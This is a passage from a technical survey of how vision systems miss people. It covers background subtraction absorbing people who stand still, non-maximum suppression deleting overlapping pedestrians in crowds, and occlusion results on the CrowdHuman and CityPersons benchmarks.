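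A full step to the side usually makes the person reappear, at least in part, because they now cover pixels that have shown only tarmac. The mixture also recovers better than the running average when somebody leaves. Stauffer and Grimson point out that the old background colour stays in the mixture with its mean and variance intact, so the software can recognise the tarmac again at once. At OpenCV's default setting, this works unless the person has stood there for at least about 45 seconds. By then the tarmac has dropped out of the background, so a ghost appears for around two seconds when the person leaves.

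The same memory can hide a person who comes back. If a guard stands in one place for 14 seconds, the uniform's colour reaches a weight of about 0.5 in the pixels it covers. Ten seconds after the guard leaves, the weight is still around 0.3, well above the 0.1 needed to count as background. If the guard returns to exactly the same spot in the same light, those pixels count as background immediately.

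### Slower learning and changing light

Lowering the learning rate keeps a motionless person in the foreground for longer, but it also makes the model slower to adapt to changes in the light. When the sun comes out, a wall can change to a colour that matches none of its Gaussians. The software can't distinguish this from a person in a pale coat, so the wall stays in the foreground for as many frames as the person would. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a motionless person stays visible for 42 seconds, and a false alarm from a patch of sunlight lasts just as long.

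Stauffer and Grimson saw this outdoors, where their system ran almost continuously for 16 months. After a quick change in cloud cover, it sometimes needed 10 to 20 seconds to settle on a new set of background colours.

Gradual changes are easier because the model can follow them, though with a delay. If the brightness of a wall keeps rising by one level a second, a running average at 25 frames a second ends up about 4 levels behind with a learning rate of 0.01, and about 40 levels behind with a rate of 0.001. A gap of 4 levels is small enough to ignore, but a gap of 40 would exceed the threshold of 25 in the car-park example, so the whole wall would show up as a moving object.

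*Regularized Background Adaptation* (Lin, Chuang and Liu, 2011) describes the same conflict between tolerating changes in the background and staying sensitive to unusual objects in the foreground. It proposes adjusting the learning rate as conditions change, instead of fixing one value for the whole scene. This can help if the software knows which pixels need slower learning, but colour alone doesn't distinguish a motionless person from a newly lit wall.

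Many users also want absorption, so that a parked car or a moved chair eventually stops setting off the alarm. *Background Subtraction*, a paper on improving the ViBe method, notes that some users of video surveillance only want to know whether anything in the scene is moving. A shop that counts people walking through its door also loses little if the software absorbs someone who has stopped. But a system that watches for people who have collapsed on a floor could absorb the person it is meant to detect.

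### Results on objects that stop and start

CDnet, a benchmark for motion-detection software, has separate categories for ordinary movement and for objects that stop and start. *Overview and Benchmarking of Motion Detection Methods* (Jodoin, Piérard and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2012 version, which contains 31 videos in six categories. People labelled most of its nearly 90,000 frames pixel by pixel. The baseline videos are fairly easy. The "intermittent object motion" videos show, for example, cars that park or drive off and bags left behind.

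The usual score is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. ICAR-CNR, an Italian research institute, reports that its method SOBS_CF scores 0.930 on the baseline videos and 0.581 on those with intermittent motion. *Sample-based integrated background subtraction and shadow detection* compares seven other methods, apparently on the same scale.

| Method | Baseline | Intermittent object motion |
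|---|---|---|
| SBBS | 0.919 | 0.680 |
| KDE | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| SC-SOBS | 0.933 | 0.592 |
| ViBe | 0.870 | 0.507 |
| PBAS | 0.924 | 0.575 |
| CPDS | 0.921 | 0.741 |
| DPGMM | 0.929 | 0.542 |

All seven methods scored lower on intermittent motion, and for six of them it was the hardest category in the benchmark. The exception, CPDS, scored highest of the seven on intermittent motion but lowest on videos from a shaking camera, at 0.487. This may reflect a trade-off between continuing to detect stopped objects and ignoring irrelevant changes, but one method isn't enough to establish it.

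Objects that disappear account for only part of the drop in score. In ICAR-CNR's more detailed figures for SOBS_CF, the share of foreground pixels it missed rose from 6.5% to 23.6%, while the share of background pixels it wrongly marked as foreground rose from 0.2% to 6.2%. Precision fell from 93% to 55%. Many of the wrongly marked pixels are probably ghosts, left by objects that were part of the background until they moved away.

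CDnet also counts pixels, not people. Missing 23.6% of the foreground pixels could mean losing about a quarter of every object or missing about one object in four entirely, and the first would matter much less to a guard watching the screen. The category includes many vehicles and bags as well as people. The results are good evidence that these methods have trouble with objects that stop, but they don't give a miss rate for people who stand still.

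### Other sensors that respond to change

Some sensors discard unchanging information before any software receives it. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a set proportion. If the camera is fixed and the light is steady, the pixels that cover a motionless person send almost nothing but noise. If the camera is on a moving vehicle, the same person produces plenty of signals, because the vehicle's movement shifts the whole picture.

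Passive infrared sensors, which operate burglar alarms and automatic lights, respond to changes in the heat that reaches them. A lens divides the room into zones, and a warm body crossing from one zone to the next produces a pulse. Somebody reading at a desk produces hardly any pulses, so office lights sometimes go out while people are still working.

Radar receives reflections from a motionless person, but also from walls and furniture. Software often removes this static clutter by subtracting an average of recent reflections or discarding everything with no measurable speed. Either step can also remove the person. Breathing moves the chest by a few millimetres, so a sensitive radar can still find someone sitting quietly if its software looks for such small movements.

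### Keeping hold of someone who stops

One remedy is to update the background model only at pixels the software currently classifies as background. A person who stops then stays in the foreground indefinitely, because the software no longer updates the pixels they cover. Jodoin and colleagues point out that the model can then never correct a false alarm. If someone moves a chair, the chair and the patch of floor it used to cover both stay in the foreground until somebody resets the system. Some methods compromise by keeping the whole object in the foreground for a fixed time and then absorbing it into the background.

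ViBe reduces ghosts by spreading background colours into them. It stores a set of past colours for each pixel, and sometimes copies a background colour into a neighbouring pixel's set. A ghost shows bare floor, so it soon matches the colours that spread in from the floor around it. A real person seldom matches those colours and so stays detected for longer. ViBe's score of 0.507 on intermittent motion suggests that this has a limited effect.

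A system can also run two background models, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly. With learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001, a person who stops becomes background in the quick model after 0.4 seconds and in the slow one after 42 seconds. If a pixel is background in the quick model and foreground in the slow one, something has arrived and stopped there. The reverse suggests that an object has left and uncovered the floor.

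This two-model method identifies stopped objects for over 40 seconds, but it needs roughly twice the memory and computing. It responds the same way to a person, a suitcase and a new patch of sunlight. After 42 seconds, neither model detects the person any longer.

A person detector run on each frame separately finds people by their appearance, so it has no absorption time. But it brings back the problems with occlusion and posture, and those errors persist when someone stands still, because a motionless person behind a counter looks nearly the same in every frame.

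Running a neural network on every frame from every camera takes much more computing power than background subtraction, so systems commonly run the detector only when a motion test finds something. This works well for a person who walks in, but if the system requires movement before each new check, it can lose a person who stops, even though the detector would have recognised them easily.

The two approaches can also work together. *BSUV-Net* (Tezcan, 2020) trains a neural network to do background subtraction using semantic maps, which label each pixel by the kind of thing it shows. The network outperformed earlier methods on several measures, including recall and precision, when tested on CDnet videos that were not in its training data. Semantic labels can help the software keep a motionless person in the foreground while it absorbs a patch of sunlight into the background. However, the overall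 result doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopped objects.

People don't normally vanish from the middle of a room, so if a tracker has followed someone to a spot and nobody has left it, the system can assume that the person is still there. It should keep the box in place until the pixels look like the empty floor again. It can also stop updating the background model inside the box, so that the person doesn't become part of the background.

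An ordinary tracker doesn't do this by itself. When Stauffer and Grimson's tracker finds no matching foreground region, it keeps predicting the track's position, but it lowers the track's fitness score each time and eventually deletes the track. ByteTrack, described earlier, drops an unmatched track after 30 frames. A longer memory keeps track of more motionless people, but it also keeps more boxes for people who have left unnoticed behind someone else. It doesn't help with a person who was already motionless when the system started, because the system never had a track of them.

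### Where these systems are still in use

Background subtraction is still attractive because it needs no training images and little computing power. Stauffer and Grimson processed 11 to 13 small frames a second on a 1990s workstation. OpenCV 5.0 still includes Zivkovic's method, so anyone building a camera system can add it with a few lines of code. Passive infrared sensors are still standard in alarms and automatic lighting, where failing to detect someone often does no more than leave an office dark.

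This matters more in a swimming pool, where a person lying motionless on the bottom is an emergency. Suppose a pool's alarm should sound after someone has lain still for 10 seconds. With OpenCV's default settings, the swimmer would become background after about two seconds. Keeping the swimmer in the foreground for the full 10 seconds at 25 frames a second would require a learning rate of about 0.0004. Each sudden change in the light on the water could then cause a 10-second false alarm, unless another part of the system filtered it out.

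It is hard to find documented accidents that investigators have traced to this kind of absorption. This is weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because once the model has absorbed a swimmer into the background, its output looks the same as it would for an empty pool. Investigators would need the original video and the software's settings to tell an absorbed swimmer from an empty pool.

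## People hidden behind other people in a crowd

A woman standing in front of a man hides part of him, as a parked car would, but the detector can also mistake her legs and torso for his. It may then place the man's box partly on the woman, or draw one box around both. Even if it places both boxes correctly, non-maximum suppression (NMS) can delete his as a duplicate.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Repulsion Loss*, measured how often the pedestrians a detector misses are partly hidden by other pedestrians. They ran Faster R-CNN on CityPersons street images and counted only people who were at most 35% hidden. About 60% of the people it missed were at least 10% hidden. Nearly 60% of those, or roughly a third of all misses, also overlapped another pedestrian.

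Wang and colleagues conclude that people hidden by other people are harder to detect than people hidden by objects. When they set the confidence threshold to allow 100 false alarms in the 500 test images, people who overlapped others made up 60.7% of the occluded people the detector missed. They also made up 59% of all the occluded people, so the detector missed them about as often as people behind objects. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to allow 500 false alarms, the share rose to 69.2%. A lower threshold can't recover someone whose box non-maximum suppression (NMS) has already deleted.

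### How non-maximum suppression deletes a person

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, set out the standard NMS algorithm step by step:

1. List all the boxes with their scores.
2. Move the highest-scoring box from the list to the results.
3. Delete every box on the list whose intersection over union (IoU) with that box exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

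The algorithm uses only scores and coordinates. It never consults the image, so it can't check whether a box contains a second head.

Suppose the woman's box and the man's are both 40 pixels wide and equally tall, and his lies 12 pixels to the right of hers. She scores 0.95 and he scores 0.80. The network has also produced a duplicate box for the woman, 8 pixels to the left of the correct one, with a score of 0.70. For boxes of equal size and width $w$, shifted sideways by $d$ pixels,

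$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}=\frac{40-12}{40+12}=\frac{28}{52}\approx 0.54$$

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps the woman's box and deletes the duplicate, whose IoU with it is 0.67. It also deletes the man's box, although the network had detected him with a high score.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 keeps the man's box and still removes the duplicate. At 0.7 all three boxes remain, and the detector reports three people where there are two. A threshold of 0.6 works only because the duplicate overlaps the woman's box more than the man's box does. If the duplicate were 12 pixels to the left, its IoU with the woman's box would be 0.54, the same as the man's, and no threshold could remove the duplicate and keep the man's box.

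### The CrowdHuman dataset

Street datasets contain few tightly packed groups, so *CrowdHuman* drew its images from web searches for parties, sports, busy crossings and similar scenes. It discarded images with few people or little overlap, which left 15,000 for training, 4,370 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The training images contain 22.6 people each on average, compared with 6.5 in CityPersons. Each image has an average of 2.4 pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5, compared with 0.32 in CityPersons. Because of this selection, a detector's miss rate on CrowdHuman is a poor guide to its miss rate on an ordinary street camera.

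For each person, annotators drew separate boxes around the whole body, the visible part and the head. Most researchers test on the whole-body boxes and report average precision and the log-average miss rate. Some add the Jaccard index, which compares the set of accepted detections with the set of real people.

CrowdHuman's first baseline, a version of Faster R-CNN, had a log-average miss rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.8% for the same design trained and tested on CityPersons. Some of this difference comes from the measure, because a limit of one false alarm per image is stricter on CrowdHuman, which averages 22.6 people per image, than on CityPersons, which averages 6.5.

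Researchers have also tested NMS without a detector by applying it to the boxes that annotators drew. In *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020), NMS kept the boxes of only 95.0% of the people in the validation images. *NMS by Representative Region* (2020) reports a loss of nearly 10% at a relatively low overlap threshold and 1% at a threshold of 0.7. NMS would therefore remove some people even from a perfect detector's output.

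*Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tried six thresholds with a real detector. The second column shows the distance two people need between them for NMS to keep both, calculated with the formula above for boxes 40 pixels wide.

| NMS threshold | Distance needed (pixels) | Average precision | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 48.5% |
| 0.4 | 17.1 | 80.7 | 44.6% |
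| 0.5 | 13.3 | 85.8 | 42.9% |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 88.1 | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 87.1 | 56.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 82.8 | 68.5% |

The miss rate rises when the overlap threshold goes above 0.5, even though a higher threshold deletes fewer correct detections, because the surviving duplicates use up the permitted false alarms. The detector then has to run at a higher confidence threshold, which makes it miss other people. Average precision penalises low-scoring false alarms less, and it peaks at an overlap threshold of 0.6.

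### Lowering scores and adapting the threshold

Bodla and colleagues proposed reducing the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Each time their algorithm accepts a box $M$, it multiplies the score $s_i$ of every remaining box $b_i$ by a factor that shrinks as the overlap grows:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\,\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(M,b_i)^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With the paper's usual setting of $\sigma=0.5$, the man's score falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.56, or about 0.45. The duplicate's score falls from 0.70 to 0.29, and then to 0.23 once the algorithm accepts the man's box and applies the penalty again. A confidence threshold of 0.4 would keep the man and discard the duplicate, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard both.

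The penalty grows as people stand closer together. If the man were 6 pixels from the woman, his box's IoU with hers would be 0.74 and his score would drop to 0.27. Liu, Huang and Wang (2019), in *Adaptive NMS*, object that Soft-NMS still treats heavy overlap as a sign of a false alarm, which is reasonable for isolated people but often wrong in a crowd.

They made the threshold depend on how crowded each spot is. They define a person's density as the largest IoU between that person's box and anyone else's, and train a small extra network to estimate it. When NMS accepts a box $M$ with estimated density $d_M$, it uses the threshold

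$$N_M=\max(N_t,\,d_M)$$

where $N_t$ is the usual value, such as 0.5. The woman's density is 0.54, so the man's box lies exactly at her new threshold. An estimate slightly above 0.54 saves him, and one slightly below deletes him. The duplicate, at 0.67, disappears in both cases.

*NOH-NMS* (2020) criticises the use of a single threshold for everything around a person. Nobody is standing to the woman's left, but a duplicate box 13 pixels to that side has an IoU of 0.51 with hers and would be kept if her threshold rose to 0.54. Liu and colleagues show false alarms of this general kind in their own failure cases, where the threshold had risen to 0.73 and 0.81.

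Another way to keep the man's box from being discarded is to compare smaller parts of the body. *NMS by Representative Region* compares boxes around the visible parts. If only a 12-pixel strip of the man shows beside the woman, his visible box doesn't overlap hers, so it is kept at any threshold. *Double Anchor R-CNN for Human Detection in a Crowd* (2019) pairs each body with a head, since heads in a crowd tend to overlap less. Both methods need the network to find the smaller part and match it to the right person. Smaller parts aren't necessarily easier to find. In the first tests on CrowdHuman, the miss rate was 55.9% for visible parts and 52.1% for heads, compared with 50.4% for whole bodies.

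### Training the network for overlapping people

Wang and colleagues left NMS unchanged and tried to make the boxes more accurate. Ordinary training penalises a predicted box for being far from its target, but adds nothing if the box has drifted onto a neighbour. Their repulsion loss adds two terms:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{Attr}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{RepGT}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{RepBox}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{Attr}}$ is the ordinary penalty for distance from the target. $L_{\mathrm{RepGT}}$ penalises a prediction for covering a neighbour's true box, and $L_{\mathrm{RepBox}}$ penalises overlap between predictions for different people. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ worked best at 0.5 each.

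In the best-performing version of $L_{\mathrm{RepGT}}$, the penalty is $-\ln(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the neighbour's box that the prediction covers. A correct box for the man covers 70% of the woman's, so its penalty is 1.20. If the prediction drifts 6 pixels towards her, it covers 85% and the penalty rises to 1.90. Even the correct box is penalised, so the attraction term has to stop the prediction from moving too far away from her.

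This can't stop NMS from deleting the man's box at a threshold of 0.5, because his correct box already overlaps the woman's too much. It helps people who stand a little further apart. If he were 16 pixels from her, the IoU of their correct boxes would be 0.43, which is below the threshold, but a drift of 4 pixels would raise it to 0.54 and NMS would delete his box.

Chu and colleagues built a detector, usually called CrowdDet, in which each candidate box predicts two boxes instead of one. A candidate that overlaps one member of a close pair nearly always overlaps the other, and neighbouring candidates contain almost identical features, so it is difficult to train one candidate to output only one person and the next to output only the other. If there is only one person, either of the two predicted boxes can have a low person score. During training, the software compares the two boxes with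 the real people in both possible orders and uses the order with the smaller error.

They also added an exception to NMS, so that a box can't delete another from the same candidate. A candidate between the woman and the man can now output both, and her box no longer removes his. Average precision on CrowdHuman rose from 85.8 to only 87.4 without this exception, but to 90.3 with it and 90.7 after a further correction step. A third person in the same place would have no output, but such tight groups of three are rare even in CrowdHuman.

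### Detectors without NMS

DETR, a design from 2020, removes NMS. It starts with a fixed set of queries, which are learned lists of numbers, and each query produces one box and a score. The network repeatedly compares the queries with the image and with one another, so one query's score can depend on whether another query already covers the same person. As in other detectors without NMS, training pairs each real person with exactly one prediction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection*, attribute the removal of duplicates to the comparisons between queries.

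In the example, one query should output a box for the woman and another a box for the man, while a third query that also outputs a box for the woman should get a score near zero. The network still has to tell a second person from a second box on the same person. Unlike NMS, it can use evidence from the image, such as another shoulder or a different coat, but it has to learn to do this from features that are very similar when people stand close together.

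The original DETR did badly at detecting people in crowds. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) reports a log-average miss rate of 80.1% on CrowdHuman, compared with 54.9% for FCOS, a convolutional detector that uses NMS. *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had found that DETR produced more false alarms in crowds than convolutional detectors did. It proposes fixing this by choosing training samples better.

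In *Progressive End-to-End Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that Sparse R-CNN, a later query-based detector, often placed several boxes on the same person in a crowd, duplicates that NMS would have removed. Their version first accepts the high-scoring predictions, then processes the remaining queries again with information about accepted boxes nearby. A query whose person already has a box should then receive a lower score. Lin and colleagues instead used the visible parts of people to guide the network towards useful features.

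### What the remedies gained

The table gives results before and after each change. The starting detectors differ, so comparing the gains doesn't show which change works best. All but the last row come from 2017 to 2020 and are now mostly of historical interest.

| Remedy | Images | Average precision | Log-average miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NMS | CrowdHuman | 85.8 → 88.2 | 42.9% → 42.9% | Chu and colleagues |
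| Repulsion loss | CityPersons | – | 14.6% → 13.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Density-adaptive threshold | CrowdHuman | 83.1 → 84.7 | 52.4% → 49.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Two people per candidate | CrowdHuman | 85.8 → 90.7 | 42.9% → 41.4% | Chu and colleagues |
| One prediction per person, no NMS | CrowdHuman | 81.7 → 90.8 | 57.6% → 49.3% | *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* |
| Density-guided queries (2025) | STCrowd | 89.6 → 91.4 | 39.5% → 33.2% | *CrowdQuery* (2025) |

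Soft-NMS raised average precision without improving the miss rate. Chu and colleagues also found that it detected the same number of people as ordinary NMS at a confidence threshold of 0.7. The counts match because, under Soft-NMS's formula, a box that overlaps an accepted one by more than 0.5 keeps at most 61% of its score and can't reach the threshold.

The adaptive threshold helped most where people overlapped most. It cut the miss rate from 52.0% to 23.8% for CityPersons pedestrians with a density above 0.7, but made almost no difference for those below 0.4. The dataset contains so few people in the densest group that the size of that improvement is uncertain.

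When Chu and colleagues' detector predicted two people per candidate, it found 74.6% of the people in CrowdHuman who overlapped someone else by more than 0.5, up from 64.9%. For everyone else, the share found rose from 85.0% to 86.1%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 20 percentage points to 11.5. The new method prevents much of the deletion by NMS, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from weak or confused features, which no change to NMS can repair.

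### Does removing NMS solve the problem?

*What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* reports a fairly direct test of how many people non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes. RetinaNet was trained to make one prediction per person, and the same trained network was then run with and without NMS. Without NMS, it found 98.1% of the people in CrowdHuman, counting even very low-scoring boxes. With NMS, it found 93.2%, so NMS removed about one person in twenty. The same experiment with FCOS gave 97.6% without NMS and 92.3% with it.

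However, the log-average miss rate hardly changed. For RetinaNet, it was 49.3% without NMS and 49.9% with it. For FCOS, it was 48.2% without NMS and 49.0% with it. Many of the recovered people probably had scores too low to count at the permitted number of false alarms. NMS may also have removed some remaining duplicates, offsetting part of the damage it did.

Compared with the ordinary RetinaNet in the table, though, the miss rate fell by more than 8 points, and most of that gain remained when NMS was switched back on. The new training seems to have mattered more than the absence of NMS. Removing NMS ensures that no correct box is deleted for overlapping another. But the network must then learn to tell neighbouring people from duplicate boxes, and when it fails, it gives a real person a low score or a duplicate a high one.

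Zheng and colleagues' detector reached a higher average precision on CrowdHuman than Chu and colleagues' CrowdDet (92.0 versus 90.7), but both had a log-average miss rate of 41.4%. Chu and colleagues lowered the miss rate to 38.7% by adding their method to a stronger base detector, Cascade R-CNN, while still using non-maximum suppression (NMS).

The same thing happened in 2025 with *CrowdQuery*, which adds estimates of local crowd density to a DETR-type detector. On STCrowd, another dataset of crowded scenes, it had the highest average precision of the methods compared, at 91.4. But CrowdDet, by then five years old, still had the lowest miss rate, at 30.7% against *CrowdQuery*'s 33.2%. The scores of all the detectors that used queries also fluctuated more during training than CrowdDet's.

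Small detectors still perform well below large ones. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), with 2.5 million adjustable parameters, scored an average precision of 80.9 on CrowdHuman, 0.8 points above a rival with more parameters. CrowdDet, a much larger network, scored higher in 2020. On CityPersons, *DensePed-Lite* raised precision from 76.0% to 79.7% but recall only from 51.3% to 52.9%, so it reduced false alarms more than misses.

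*Human3R* (2025) reconstructs people's bodies in three dimensions from video. It divides each image into patches and identifies each person by the patch containing their head. If two people overlap so much that both heads fall in the same patch, it has difficulty telling them apart.

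## What the CityPersons benchmark shows about partly hidden pedestrians

On ordinary streets, parked cars, signs, hedges and other people hide pedestrians. Researchers most often test detectors for such scenes on the CityPersons street images, whose labels record how much of each pedestrian is visible. In a comparison by Feifel and colleagues, the best detector had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% for pedestrians who were at least 65% visible and 32.6% for less visible ones.

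### How annotators labelled what they couldn't see

The images come from Cityscapes, an earlier dataset whose annotators traced the outline of every person. An outline follows only the visible part of the body, so Zhang and colleagues built a tool that showed annotators one outlined pedestrian at a time. The annotator drew a line from the top of the head to a point midway between the feet, guessing where the feet were if a car hid them. The software turned this line into a whole-body box 0.41 times as wide as it was tall, and drew a second box tightly around the outline. The visibility ratio is calculated from these two boxes.

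CityPersons has labels for 35,016 people in 5,000 images. Annotators also marked 13,172 "ignore" regions, which contain things like posters, mannequins and reflections. Detections in these regions don't affect a detector's score.

To test whether estimating the hidden parts of the body helped, Zhang and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN detector on tight boxes and another on whole-body boxes. The log-average miss rate was 21.3% with tight boxes and 15.1% with whole-body boxes. Some of that gain comes from the test itself, which also uses whole-body boxes and so penalises tight ones.

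### Scores for visible and hidden pedestrians

CityPersons scores normally cover pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The "bare" subset contains those with a visibility ratio of 0.90 or more, and the "partial" subset those between 0.65 and 0.90. The "reasonable" subset combines the two, and most papers use it for their main score. Everyone below 0.65 is in the "heavy" subset, including the man behind the parked car, whose ratio was 0.30. The table shows the log-average miss rates that Feifel and colleagues collected.

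| Detector | Bare | Partial | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRNet (2020) | 6.8% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 53.3% |
| NOH-NMS (2020) | 6.6% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 53.0% |
| Repulsion loss (2018) | 6.3% | 13.4% | 10.9% | 52.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| Beta R-CNN (2020) | 6.4% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 47.1% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 43.9% |
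| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | – | – | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | – | – | 8.7% | 32.6% |

Scores on the heavy subset are roughly four to five times those on the reasonable subset. They also vary more, spanning about 21 points compared with 2.3, so two detectors with nearly the same score on the reasonable subset can differ greatly on hidden people.

Some of that variation may come from the definition of "heavy". *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) leaves people with visibility below 0.2, the hardest to see, out of its heavy subset. It lists the same 11.0% for CSP on the reasonable subset but 39.4% on the heavy one, about ten points below the figure in the table. Its own Cascade R-CNN scored 37.1% with this cutoff, close to the 36.9% in the table, so the table's heavy column may mix the two definitions. If F2DNet's 32.6% also leaves out people below 0.2,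 its lead over CSP is about 7 points instead of 17.

The scores are also several years old. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) listed 11.3% as the lowest score on the reasonable subset, and the lowest score fell by about a quarter over the next four years. Later detectors may well have done better than F2DNet, but newer papers often use other measures. *DensePed-Lite* reports precision and recall on CityPersons, and *Occlusion for Free* reports average precision, so their results can't be added to the table.

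Other street datasets show a similar gap. On Caltech, an older set of video from around Los Angeles, Hasan and colleagues list CSP's miss rate as 5.0% on the reasonable subset and 46.6% on heavily occluded pedestrians. On EuroCity Persons, Faster R-CNN had a lower miss rate than YOLOv3 on the reasonable subset (7.3% against 8.5%) but a much higher one on the heavily occluded subset (52.0% against 37.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by the usual score, which covers only the reasonable subset, would have picked the detector that missed more of the heavily occluded people.

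### How misses increase as less of the body shows

The miss rates quoted earlier from *Occlusion for Free* come from KITTI, another set of street images filmed from a car. KITTI's annotators sorted pedestrians into broad categories by eye. YOLOv8x, a large general-purpose detector trained on KITTI, missed 3% of visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. These are plain miss rates, so the 27% isn't directly comparable with F2DNet's 32.6%, which is a log-average miss rate. The KITTI test set is also small, with 709 labelled pedestrians.

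Occlusion may not explain the whole difference. Among the pedestrians the detector found, the occluded ones were 16.9 metres away on average and the visible ones 13.2 metres, and distance also makes people harder to detect. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of occlusion in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). They assembled pictures of 820 people, some behind real obstacles and others behind objects pasted into the image, and graded the occlusion in steps of ten percentage points, with at least 55 people at each step.

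Most of the seven general-purpose detectors tested on these pictures began to miss noticeably more people once over half of the body was hidden, though RetinaNet did so from about 30%. Two versions of SSD, a fast one-stage detector, still found most people at up to 60% occlusion, but produced about 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. In one picture of a partly hidden person, Faster R-CNN drew four boxes and gave the correct one a confidence score of 0.88. SSD drew 84 boxes and gave the correct one only about 0.2, so a confidence threshold of 0.25 would have discarded it.

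Which part of the body is hidden may matter too. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate on EuroCity Persons was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose.

The small difference for the head doesn't show that covering it hardly matters, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues also count an eye as hidden when the person faces away from the camera, and detectors found people seen from behind slightly more easily than people facing the camera. The figures for the legs are also hard to interpret. A car that hides someone's hips usually hides their knees and ankles too, so a hidden hip often means half the body is out of sight. Gilroy and colleagues tested three detectors separately on people with visible and hidden heads,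 and in both groups detection got worse as more of the person was hidden.

### People in front of the car who drop out of the score

Feifel and colleagues object that the reasonable subset can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. In their example, a group is crossing the road just ahead, and the box measurements exclude one of the people most important to detect. The subset still includes many small, distant people on pavements.

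The fixed width of the whole-body box can cause this even when nothing is in the way. Suppose a woman who is 200 pixels tall in the image stands side-on to the camera with her legs together, and her outline is 52 pixels wide. Her whole-body box is 0.41 × 200, or 82 pixels wide, so her visibility ratio is

$$v=\frac{52\times200}{82\times200}\approx0.63$$

She falls into the heavy subset although nothing is hiding her. If she took a step and her outline widened to 70 pixels, her ratio would be 0.85 and she would count as reasonable. The reasonable subset is therefore more likely to leave out people who stand still in profile than people who walk. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors already miss people seen from the side more often, with a miss rate 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. A pedestrian crossing the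 road is usually side-on to an approaching car.

Feifel and colleagues propose using their pixel-based categories instead. If a person's own pixels fill less than 60% of the whole-body box, the method checks for occlusion. It classifies the occlusion as environmental if objects fill more than 70% of the box. For crowd occlusion, it checks what share of the human pixels in the box belong to that person, using half as the threshold. Mixed cases are labeled "ambiguous". Pixel labels don't record whether a hedge is in front of someone or behind them, and Feifel and colleagues expect depth measurements to improve the sorting.

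Everyone else counts as clearly visible, in either the foreground or the background. The foreground ends at the distance an automatically braking car needs to stop from 30 km/h:

$$d=d_s+d_v+\left\lceil\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right\rceil+\lceil v\,t\rceil=2+4+12+4=22\ \text{metres}$$

Here $d_s$ is a safety margin of 2 metres and $d_v$ is the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front. The third term is the braking distance at $v$ = 8.33 metres a second, with $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3, which is low for a dry road. The last term is the distance the car covers during a processing time $t$ of 0.4 seconds. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole metre. A person 1.7 metres tall at this distance is about 190 pixels high in the image, so Feifel and colleagues count anyone at least 190 pixels high as foreground.

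The boundary depends heavily on speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, where a person is only about 90 pixels high. Many of the people in the "background" would then be within the stopping distance.

### What the new categories showed

The validation images contain 348 pedestrians in the foreground and 1,269 in the background, so the "reasonable" score mostly reflects distant people. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 on each of four backbones, and averaged the log-average miss rates for each backbone.

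| Backbone | Reasonable | Foreground | Background | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The last column counts only "ghosts", which are false alarms that aren't close to a real person. For example, a tight box around the head and shoulders of the man behind the car is a false alarm under the usual rules but not a ghost, though the man still counts as missed.

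The backbones rank in the same order on the background as on the reasonable subset, but not on the foreground, where FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last to second. But the foreground scores overlap a lot between training runs, so only the lead of BGC-HRNet-w32 over the weaker backbones seems fairly reliable.

Feifel and colleagues also looked for a threshold at which a detector misses nobody in the foreground. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone at a threshold of 0.01, though never more than one person in 348. But low thresholds let through many ghosts. The best detector on this measure produced 0.48 ghosts per image when its threshold was set to miss as few foreground pedestrians as possible. At 30 images a second, that would be about 14 false pedestrians every second, before a tracker filtered any out.

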